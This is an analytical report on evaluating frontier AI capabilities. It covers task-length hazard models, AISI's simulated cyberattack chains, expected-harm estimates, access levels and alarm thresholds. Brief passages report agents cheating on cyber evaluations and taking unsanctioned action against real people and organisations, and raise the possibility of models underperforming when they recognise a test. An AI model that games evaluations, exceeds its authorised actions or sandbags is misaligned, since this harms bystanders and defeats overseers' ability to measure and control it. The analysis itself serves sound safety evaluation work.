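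Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao works it out exactly in a model where each task multiplies a common hazard by its own level of difficulty. If the fitted Weibull shape is 0.6, the true shape within each task can be anything from 0.6 upwards, because some mixture of difficulties will produce the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted shape was 0.53. Zhao also shows that a curve of the type METR uses is compatible with a constant hazard in every task if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition on METR's figures, but Zhao's own fit to its results on an earlier suite is steeper and is compatible only with a rising hazard. More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, since even a perfectly measured curve has it.

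### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate the two explanations. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard for an agent with a two-hour horizon, it would succeed about half the time on each, and six independent runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 instead always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

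Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same pattern across all 228 tasks and 26 models. If a task's length determined the chance of success and runs were independent, they would expect the runs to all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets. This figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual figure was 83%, so the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

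Repeated runs can also test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because both probabilities are the square of the chance of succeeding once at the one-hour task. The curve for two successes in a row should therefore be the ordinary curve with every horizon halved. If the horizons shrink by less than half, the chance of success on a task of given difficulty falls faster with length than a constant hazard implies.

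METR's data tend to show a rising hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than for one success. A constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter. In Zhao's main analysis of the 228-task suite, the median model had a shape parameter of about 1.5 after accounting for differences in difficulty. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard.

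The evidence for a rising hazard is much less secure. Nine of the ten leading models showed one in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together tend to fail together, for example through a fault in the testing software, their results will match too often and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao found no sign of this in the newer suite, but the check could easily have missed a modest effect.

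### The same steps in a longer task

Even a perfect estimate from repeated runs would describe whole tasks rather than moments within them. Reading it as a hazard that changes during a task requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind in four experiments, having chosen the main comparisons in advance.

The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplied the current number by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare performance on identical steps. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

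In all four experiments, models did worse on the same steps when the task was longer. In three experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of runs with all of the first 24 steps right was 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points lower when the task went on to 48. In the fourth, the share of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs with the first 48 steps right was 31.5 points lower when the task went on to 96. Some of the longer runs gave no readable answer, but counting all of those as correct still leaves a gap of at least 22.8 points. Qwen3-8B's extra failures were concentrated near the halfway mark of the longer task. In one experiment, 1.8% of the runs that reached steps 19 to 24 failed there when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

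Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists, not the request for more answers. Giving it 48-entry lists but still asking for 24 steps lowered its score by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 steps lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which could be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. An agent may therefore get much further if a person can check its work partway through and restart it.

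These were small models doing arithmetic, and nobody has shown that METR's longer tasks are harder from the start in the same way. But the experiments undermine the practice of predicting a model's success on long tasks by raising its accuracy on short ones to a higher power. In the 48-step runs of the first experiment, the share that got every step right was about 50 percentage points lower than the first half of the runs would predict if the hazard were constant.

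A model's own mistakes can also make its later steps worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues told models exactly what to do, so that the models needed no planning or outside knowledge and only had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. This fits their formula, in which a tiny gain in step accuracy greatly increases the length of task a model can complete.

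The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in the experiments accuracy per step declined as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made next. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering largely fixed it. Adding reasoning can therefore make each step more accurate and stop one error from leading to others, which could abruptly increase the length of task a model can complete.

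In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) directly compared shapes of decline across nine models and four artificial tasks. A geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same number, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026 standards, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current systems.

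A good geometric fit does not prove that the risk per step is constant. Average accuracy per step in Mittal's longer runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. If the risk per step were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. These percentages appear to rest on about 15 attempts each, but the gap is too wide for chance alone to explain.

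Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the amount of text, because success fell faster when the model could see less of its past work. This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding about longer lists. But limiting what the model could see also removed reasoning it may have needed, so the result doesn't show that longer inputs are harmless.

### One task or many

How suddenly agents become able to do tasks of a given length depends on whether the danger line concerns one particular task or the average over many. If the hazard is constant and the tasks are equally hard, the horizon has to grow 22-fold for success to rise from 10% to 90%, the same as for any chain in which every step must succeed. That takes about 18 months if horizons double every four months. On the flatter curves that fit METR's data, the required growth is about 170-fold (Weibull, shape 0.6) or 220-fold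 (METR's curve for GPT-5), which takes about two and a half years at the same rate. Differences in difficulty between tasks make average success rise more gradually, much as an unknown shared factor flattens a forecaster's curve.

Success on a single task can rise much faster. Suppose a better model improves on every task as if each task had become shorter by the same proportion. With a shape of 1.5 within tasks, the median in Zhao's main analysis, success on one task rises from 10% to 90% when the horizon grows about eightfold, which takes roughly a year. With a shape close to 1, which Zhao found for tasks that had only estimated human times, the same rise takes about 17 months.

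A single release can cover much of that distance. Cotra puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. On the same assumptions, this 2.4-fold increase would raise the success rate on one task from 25% to between 57% and 69%. On a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, the average success rate over many tasks of the same length would rise from 25% to only 44%.

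An average success rate can therefore rise slowly while the agent goes from always failing to always succeeding on individual tasks at different times. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks may already complete a particular two-hour attack every time, or never. Evaluators can't tell which from the agent's time horizon, but they often could by running the attack a few times.

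## Cyberattack chains, from single steps to expected harm

AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", is a good test of the all-steps rule because AISI reports both how many steps a model completes on average and how often it finishes. AISI built the simulation because ordinary security exercises test one skill at a time, while real intrusions chain dozens of steps across many machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish.

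Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network has no active defenders, and its designers built in a route that works. Finishing therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. AISI does not claim that the model could take over a well-defended network.

Mythos Preview first finished the attack in April 2026, and other models followed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best results were 6 and 7 completions out of 10.

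AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is of an attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that the later checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. When a test's steps must be done in order, failing an early step can hide a model's ability on later ones.

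### From average steps to the chance of finishing

AISI does not publish a success rate for each step of The Last Ones, but we can estimate one from the averages. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first step the model fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, the average number of completed steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a p of about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of completing all 32. Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies a p of about 97.6% and a 46% chance of completing them all. The table's last two columns are calculated this way and are not AISI's measurements.

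| Model | Average steps | Attempts finished | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 95.3% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 95.8% | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 97.6% | 46% |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 99.3% | 80% |

The formula explains how Mythos Preview could seem so much better than Opus 4.6 even if no single step went from impossible to possible. A gain of 2.3 percentage points per step roughly halves the error rate and more than doubles the chance of finishing the chain.

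However, the formula predicts too many completions in every row. Chance could explain any one of these gaps. A model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, and one with a 46% chance would finish three times or fewer about 25% of the time. Chance is less convincing as an explanation for all the gaps together. For the first three rows, the formula predicts about nine completions in 30 attempts, but there were only four. If the formula were right, a total that low would occur about 2% of the time.

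Part of the problem is that the averages are uncertain too. With ten attempts, an average of 16 steps could easily be three or four steps too high or too low. Counting successful and failed steps directly is better. Opus 4.6 completed about 160 steps and failed once in each of its ten attempts, a success rate of 94.1% per step, which gives a 14% chance of finishing. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps and failed at seven, which gives 96.9% per step and a 37% chance of finishing. The same method gives Kimi K3 a 19% chance. These estimates are much closer to the results, partly because they already take the completed attempts into account. Equally hard steps therefore remain a reasonable description of the data, but ten attempts per model are too few to confirm it.

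The steps may also differ in difficulty, in which case the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the chance of finishing. A model that completes 16 steps on average might finish half its attempts and fail at the first step in the rest, or it might get stuck at step 17 every time and never finish.

The position of a hard step also matters. Suppose a model succeeds 97% of the time at 31 of the steps and less often at the remaining one. If the hard step is the twentieth and the model succeeds there 29% of the time, it completes an average of 16 steps and has an 11% chance of finishing. If the hard step is the fifth, a 73% success rate there gives the same average but a 28% chance of finishing. The shortage of completions in the table is consistent with some of the later steps being unusually hard. A shared factor that made some attempts go well throughout and others badly would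 instead produce more completions than the formula predicts.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which is some direct evidence of hard steps. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Learning a single missing skill could suddenly let it complete many more steps, while getting better at following long plans would probably lead to more gradual progress.

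A completion rate also depends on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it to do better with more. Extra tokens let a model retry a step or look for another way forward, which raises its chance of completing individual steps without changing the model. A result of 0 out of 10 therefore applies only to the budget and set-up that produced it.

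Models may also leave the route the designers intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an exercise that compared two simulated networks over 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A model that finds a shortcut may need far fewer steps than the 32 in the designers' route.

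### Good at the parts, weaker at the whole

Other tests also show a gap between single skills and complete attacks. In Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the all-steps rule, that rise requires about 60% fewer errors per step. Such a reduction is plausible given Astra's perfect scores on Irregular's individual tasks in network attacks and exploitation. But those tasks are not the steps of the scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

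Astra barely improved on Sol at evading detection. That doesn't matter in The Last Ones, where alarms have no consequences, but it could be the bottleneck on a defended network. If an attack required Astra to evade detection three times, with a 52% chance each time, it would succeed at most 14% of the time, even if Astra never failed at any other step. Irregular also tested the models on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category.

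GLM-5.2 also did worse on full attack chains than its individual skills would suggest. It matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's tests of individual skills, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was three months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than individual tasks.

A bottleneck in one kind of attack may not matter in another. UK AISI / CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best models reached it on about 20. Yet Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, so its weakness at this kind of exploit did not prevent it from taking over a simulated company network.

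AI systems probably also get better at the steps of an attack at the same time, as their benchmark scores tend to rise together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber skills as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

### From a completed attack to expected harm

A high completion rate in a simulation does not tell us how much damage a model would do. To estimate that, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each type of attack:

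expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it, summed over all types of attack.

An attack's chance of success follows the all-steps rule. It is the product of the probabilities that each phase, such as getting into the network or moving between machines, succeeds given that the earlier phases did. If a phase can succeed in more than one way, the any-route rule applies within it. For example, an attacker might get into the network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

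Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of a whole country. The number of attempts, the success rates and the harm for each type are their own illustrative assumptions, chosen so that the total harm comes to $500 billion.

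One of the ten types is the takeover of a large company's network, often for ransom. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, each causing $4 million in harm, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which adds 5,000 attempts (10%). Of these, 60% succeed, the same as the later checkpoint's completion rate in The Last Ones. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten types, the extra harm is $67.9 billion.

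Most of this total depends little on whether the model can complete long attacks. Low-skill crimes such as phishing and payment fraud account for $49.65 billion. The total would be $55.9 billion with a model that finishes The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and $49.9 billion with one that never finishes it. Going from no completions to six in ten raises the expected harm by only 36%. Multiplying probabilities within an attack makes its chance of success rise steeply, but that rise has a smaller proportional effect on a total that adds up many types of attack.

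Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California's law on frontier AI treats as catastrophic. Their model puts the extra harm far above that even if the AI never completes the simulated attack. The low-skill crimes would already have pushed the total past $1 billion, so steep progress on The Last Ones could not cause the crossing. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that an annual total spread over many small crimes is not the same as one catastrophic incident. They also say that their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards, which depends on completing the simulation, does not rely on the dollar figures.

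The estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes existing attackers would not benefit from the model. If their success rate at taking over large companies also rose from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion, more than the $12 billion from new attempts. The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

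### Where the step probabilities come from

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the chance of taking over a company network by multiplying the probabilities of the separate phases. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they take from The Last Ones. They use the 60% without resolving the disagreement.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different parts of an attack. A model in The Last Ones starts inside the network and doesn't have to make money from the attack. Without the phases for getting in and for causing damage or collecting payment, the product of the remaining phase probabilities rises to about 17%. The remaining gap, a factor of about 3.5, may exist because real companies defend themselves, or because the phase probabilities describe a different attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses.

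Those probabilities come from two related works, both from 2025. Murray and colleagues, in *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling*, set out a general method with six steps:

1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and means of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that can be estimated.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose tests that indicate whether a model has the relevant abilities.
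5. Estimate how a given test result would change each quantity.
6. Combine the quantities into an overall risk.

In *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse*, Barrett and colleagues apply this kind of model to nine cyberattack scenarios and estimate the chance of success at each phase.

In the method Anterola and colleagues describe, human experts take part in a Delphi study, where they give estimates, see how the rest of the panel answered, and revise their own. Language models also give estimates, as simulated experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from the range of estimates many times, which produces a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. In Barrett and colleagues' work, the human panel studied only ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, so the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios were not checked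 against those of a human panel.

Simulated experts cost little, but a large panel of them may look more reliable than it is if its members make the same mistakes, as the AI judges in Kohli's study did.

Multiplying the phase probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole chain, even if the phases are not independent, as long as each probability is conditional on success in the earlier phases. But these conditional probabilities are difficult for experts to estimate. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three phases 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 50% of the time. In the first phase, 70% of attackers succeed. Those who succeed are more likely to be skilled, so 76% of them also succeed in the second phase, and 81% of those who pass the second succeed in the third. The chance of completing all three is 43%. An expert who answered 70% for every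 phase would get 34%.

Anterola and colleagues say their cyber model leaves out this effect, because its probabilities do not depend on the attacker's skill or account for correlation between phases. For biological attacks, they propose estimating each probability separately for attackers of a given skill level, which would account for much of the effect. They also treat the ten types of cyberattack as separate, although passwords stolen in one attack often make another possible. They suggest that a more developed model should map these connections.

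The experts' errors can be correlated too. If a panel underestimates each of seven phases by a factor of 1.1, the true product is almost twice the panel's figure. If errors of that size are unrelated and can go either way, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.3. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each phase's error separately therefore gives too narrow a range if the experts share a bias. Anterola and colleagues used single values throughout instead of running such a simulation.

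Their choice of phases also matters. Barrett and colleagues found that AI helps most with getting into a network and starting to run code there, but Anterola and colleagues say the hardest parts of The Last Ones are moving between machines and getting data out. Varying the estimates for those two phases within a plausible range moves the 8.4% to between about 5% and 12%.

### Who can use the model

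The same model can do very different amounts of harm depending on who has access to it. Anterola and colleagues represent this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. The table shows their assumptions for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Access | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
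| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's own staff | almost 0 | below $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted users varies because vetting excludes ordinary criminals more easily than government hackers, who can pose as a legitimate company. None of these factors comes from measurements of actual safeguards. Anterola and colleagues consider the conclusion robust only for unrestricted online access, where the harm stays above $1 billion even if they start from the lowest estimate of cybercrime costs. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level to bring the harm below $1 billion.

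On these assumptions, a wider release alone can push a model's expected harm past $1 billion. Releasing it to everyone instead of only vetted users multiplies that harm by about 200, while raising its completion rate on The Last Ones from zero to six in ten multiplies it by less than 1.4. Both numbers rest on guesses, so the exact comparison means little. But if vetting excludes nearly all criminals, a decision about access could matter far more than a generation of progress.

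The exposure factor is itself an aggregate. Its first part is the product of four quantities: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's capability the safeguards leave them, how heavily they can use it, and how often they escape detection. Halving all four would reduce this product to a sixteenth of its value. Leakage, for example through theft of the model, gives attackers another route and is added to the product, so even perfect checks on users cannot reduce exposure below the amount of leakage.

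Developers have given different levels of access to models with similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and offered versions with fewer guardrails to vetted defenders. Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, but GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview.

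One company's restrictions do not limit access to another company's model. When UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment in July, Moonshot AI was planning to let anyone download Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks during the tests. Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

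### Biological attacks and physical bottlenecks

Anterola and colleagues also describe the laboratory bottleneck in biological misuse. They divide a biological attack into six stages. Some depend mainly on information, while others require materials or practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory. AI has made the most progress at the informational stages.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has two informational stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and three physical stages, each with a 10% chance. The attack succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. If AI raises the chance of success at both informational stages to 95%, the attack succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts. Further improvement in the informational stages alone can raise that success rate by at most another 11% in relative terms, because those stages are already close to certain.

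Raising the chance of success from one in 4,000 to one in 1,100 adds less than 0.1 percentage points, but it multiplies the expected harm by 3.6, and a successful biological attack could do enormous harm. Anterola and colleagues argue that gains at informational stages change little while the physical bottlenecks remain. That is correct for attackers who were already likely to succeed at those stages, as an expert team may be, but the proportional increase could be large for a beginner who would otherwise fail at them.

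A physical stage may also have several alternative routes, so Anterola and colleagues warn that treating it as a single obstacle understates the risk. They do not know how many workable alternatives exist, or how much that depends on the attacker's skill.

Test results show the difference between having knowledge and completing an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 56% on questions about problems in virology experiments, on which 36 human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic's trials, which come closer to covering the whole process, show a less regular pattern. Anterola and colleagues report that help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to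 chance. A model might also perform worse because it recognises that it is being tested.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High, the level below, in biology. OpenAI considers practical laboratory skill one of the main bottlenecks for a beginner trying to make a known biological threat. Astra exceeded the company's warning level on three of the four tests of this skill, but all four consist of written questions, some with images, so they measure knowledge of laboratory work rather than the ability to do it. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level, where the concerns include helping an expert create a new biological threat.

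Researchers can check a cyber model against breach reports and simulated networks, but they can't check a model of biological attacks in the same way. Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. Estimates for each stage therefore depend on experts' judgments about events that have never happened, and they decline to give an overall figure. They also expect the physical barriers to weaken as AI systems design biological molecules and operate laboratory equipment. Tests of written knowledge might show little of this change, because models already score near the maximum on some of them.

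## How far below the line an evaluation should raise the alarm

If developers wait until a test shows that a model has reached a danger line, they may act too late. They can instead set the alarm at a lower result. The distance between that result and the line is the *evaluation margin*, which has to allow for bad luck in a small number of test runs, ability that the testers fail to draw out, progress before the next test, and the time it takes to build safeguards.

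### What a string of failures can rule out

Sampling error is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a model fails in all of n independent runs. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, then starts at zero. It ends at the rate r at which a model would fail every run only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.025

After 10 failures in a row, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate is 31%, and after 15 it is 22%. Lowering it to 10% takes about 35 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes about 370. Detecting a rare ability also takes many runs. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

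Published estimates can be more confident than this allows. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of finishing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, below 5% for both Claude Opus 4.5, which failed all 15 attempts, and Opus 4.6, which failed all 10. Supporting that figure would take 72 failures in a row. The evidence on Opus 4.5 is weaker still, because AISI let only five of the model's runs continue to the full budget of 100 million tokens. Zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

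More runs are cheap by the standards of AI development. An attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000. Harder tests need not cost more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's hardest network took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. A developer with a large budget therefore has little excuse for letting sampling error use up much of the margin.

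### A trigger that one success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose one minimum trigger for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, with the token budget, supporting software and number of runs fixed in advance. They require the lower end of the exact interval to be above zero so that a single noisy result doesn't trigger the safeguards.

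Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero adds nothing, because one success in any number of runs is enough to meet the requirement and set off the alarm. With one success in n runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is 0.25% for 10 runs and 0.0025% for 1,000, and is positive for every n. The chance of setting off the alarm also depends on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% would set it off 10% of the time in 10 runs and 95% of the time in 300, so a developer who wanted to avoid the alarm could plan fewer runs.

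To guard against a single lucky run, a rule would have to compare the lower end with a floor above zero. With ten runs, a floor of 1% requires two successes and a floor of 5% requires three. But such a rule is more likely to miss a model that can succeed. A model that succeeds 20% of the time gets at least one success in ten runs 89% of the time, at least two 62% of the time and at least three only 32% of the time.

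Anterola and colleagues chose zero because a developer can dispute any particular floor above it. For example, they credit GPT-5.5 with 2 completions in 10 attempts, while AISI reports 3. The lower bounds of the exact confidence intervals are 2.5% and 6.7%, so with a 5% floor the verdict would depend on which count was used, whereas a trigger at one success fires either way. They also argue that the first completions mark a real change of regime, since no model before 2026 had finished the attack. This argument is weaker, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail all ten runs, just as a model that never succeeds would.

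A single success may also deserve an alarm. If it is genuine, the model can do the task at least some of the time, and an attacker can retry. At a 1% success rate and $85 an attempt, a success costs $8,500 on average, if failed attempts don't alert anyone. The greater worry is that the model succeeded by exploiting a fault in the test. Reading the record of the run or doing a second batch of runs in a corrected set-up can catch that.

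Testing in two stages keeps most of the sensitivity. Suppose any success in 30 runs leads to 30 new runs, and the developer must add safeguards if at least two of the new runs succeed. A model with a true success rate of 1% would trigger the safeguards about 1% of the time, rising to about 78% for a true rate of 10% and about 99% for a true rate of 20%.

Another approach is to spread the requirement over several tasks, as Anthropic (2023) did in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when the company would strengthen its safeguards. In the test for the ability to operate and copy itself without human help, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic listed five example tasks, so three passes would have been enough. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded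 on 2% of tries would have set off the alarm about 5% of the time, and one that succeeded on 10% of tries about 77% of the time. Under this k-of-n rule, one lucky run has little effect, but a model with a fairly low success rate can still set off the alarm.

Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it expected that somebody could easily improve a model with that success rate until it succeeded much more often. It did not choose this threshold for statistical reasons.

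### Ability that the test leaves out

*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through tools, prompting, further training and token budget. If attackers put in more effort than the testers did, the model is closer to the danger line than its score suggests, and running the test more times doesn't correct this.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private cyber tests, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets, so a fixed budget may understate newer models' abilities more than older ones' and make progress look slower than it is.

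AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Under the all-steps rule, going from 5% to 30% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of 2.5. If errors halve every four months, that reduction takes about five months, but an attacker could get the same gain just by paying for more tokens. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average.

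Some tests limit the token budget on purpose. For its estimates of time horizons in cybersecurity, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with the cap, and all six without it. The cap makes models comparable over time, but a developer who bases an alarm on capped results should allow for this difference. It is unclear how far the benefit of larger budgets extends beyond cybersecurity. AISI notes that METR's results suggest they may not keep helping on all software engineering tasks.

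The software around the model can matter even more. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested 18 models as attackers on a defended corporate network. Each model controlled one machine and issued commands one at a time, with no set of tools or other supporting software. The firm's index averages a score for finding software flaws and a score for how far the model got in an intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But when Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, which gave it tools, memory and feedback, its performance "rivaled" that of Mythos.

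The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* says this closed a 67-point gap. The report doesn't go that far, because it gives neither a score for Sonnet with the harness nor a new ranking. Sonnet 5 had scored 27 for intrusion and 0 for finding flaws. If the harness had raised only the intrusion score, to Mythos's 86, Sonnet's index would have been 43, enough for fourth place. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen released the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. Still, going from a first foothold to something like Mythos's performance without retraining would be a large change.

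Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models in October and still tests them without supporting software. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks because the firm lacked specially authorised accounts. A low intrusion score for either model therefore reflects its refusal and is weak evidence about its ability. Anthropic had warned of this kind of false negative in its 2023 policy, which required testers to get around refusals on the grounds that a thief could cheaply remove a stolen model's safety training.

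How hard testers should work to draw out a model's abilities depends on who might attack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that other people may work harder at this than Google does when it assesses the risk, and concludes that tests should be conservative. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version, gave Google half marks on this point. The reviewers found no argument that Google's testing matched what real attackers would do.

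### Progress between tests

A model can also score just below the alarm and then improve before anyone tests it again. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by measuring progress in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally capable model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic promised to test models after every fourfold increase, including during a training run. It aimed to set the alarm so that a model that just reached it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

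The sixfold buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. If a model narrowly missed the alarm, its effective compute would be four times as large by the next test, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger line. Anthropic could use that margin to keep training while it finished the tests. It also planned to test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without any large new training run.

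It is hard to find the test result that corresponds to a sixfold buffer. Suppose the danger line is a 50% chance of completing a task under the all-steps rule. If errors fall in proportion to the square root of effective compute, the alarm should sound at a completion rate of about 18%. If they fall in direct proportion to effective compute, it should sound at about 1.6%. Anthropic had no measurements that could show which relationship holds for dangerous tasks, and said only that it had "aimed" for a factor of six.

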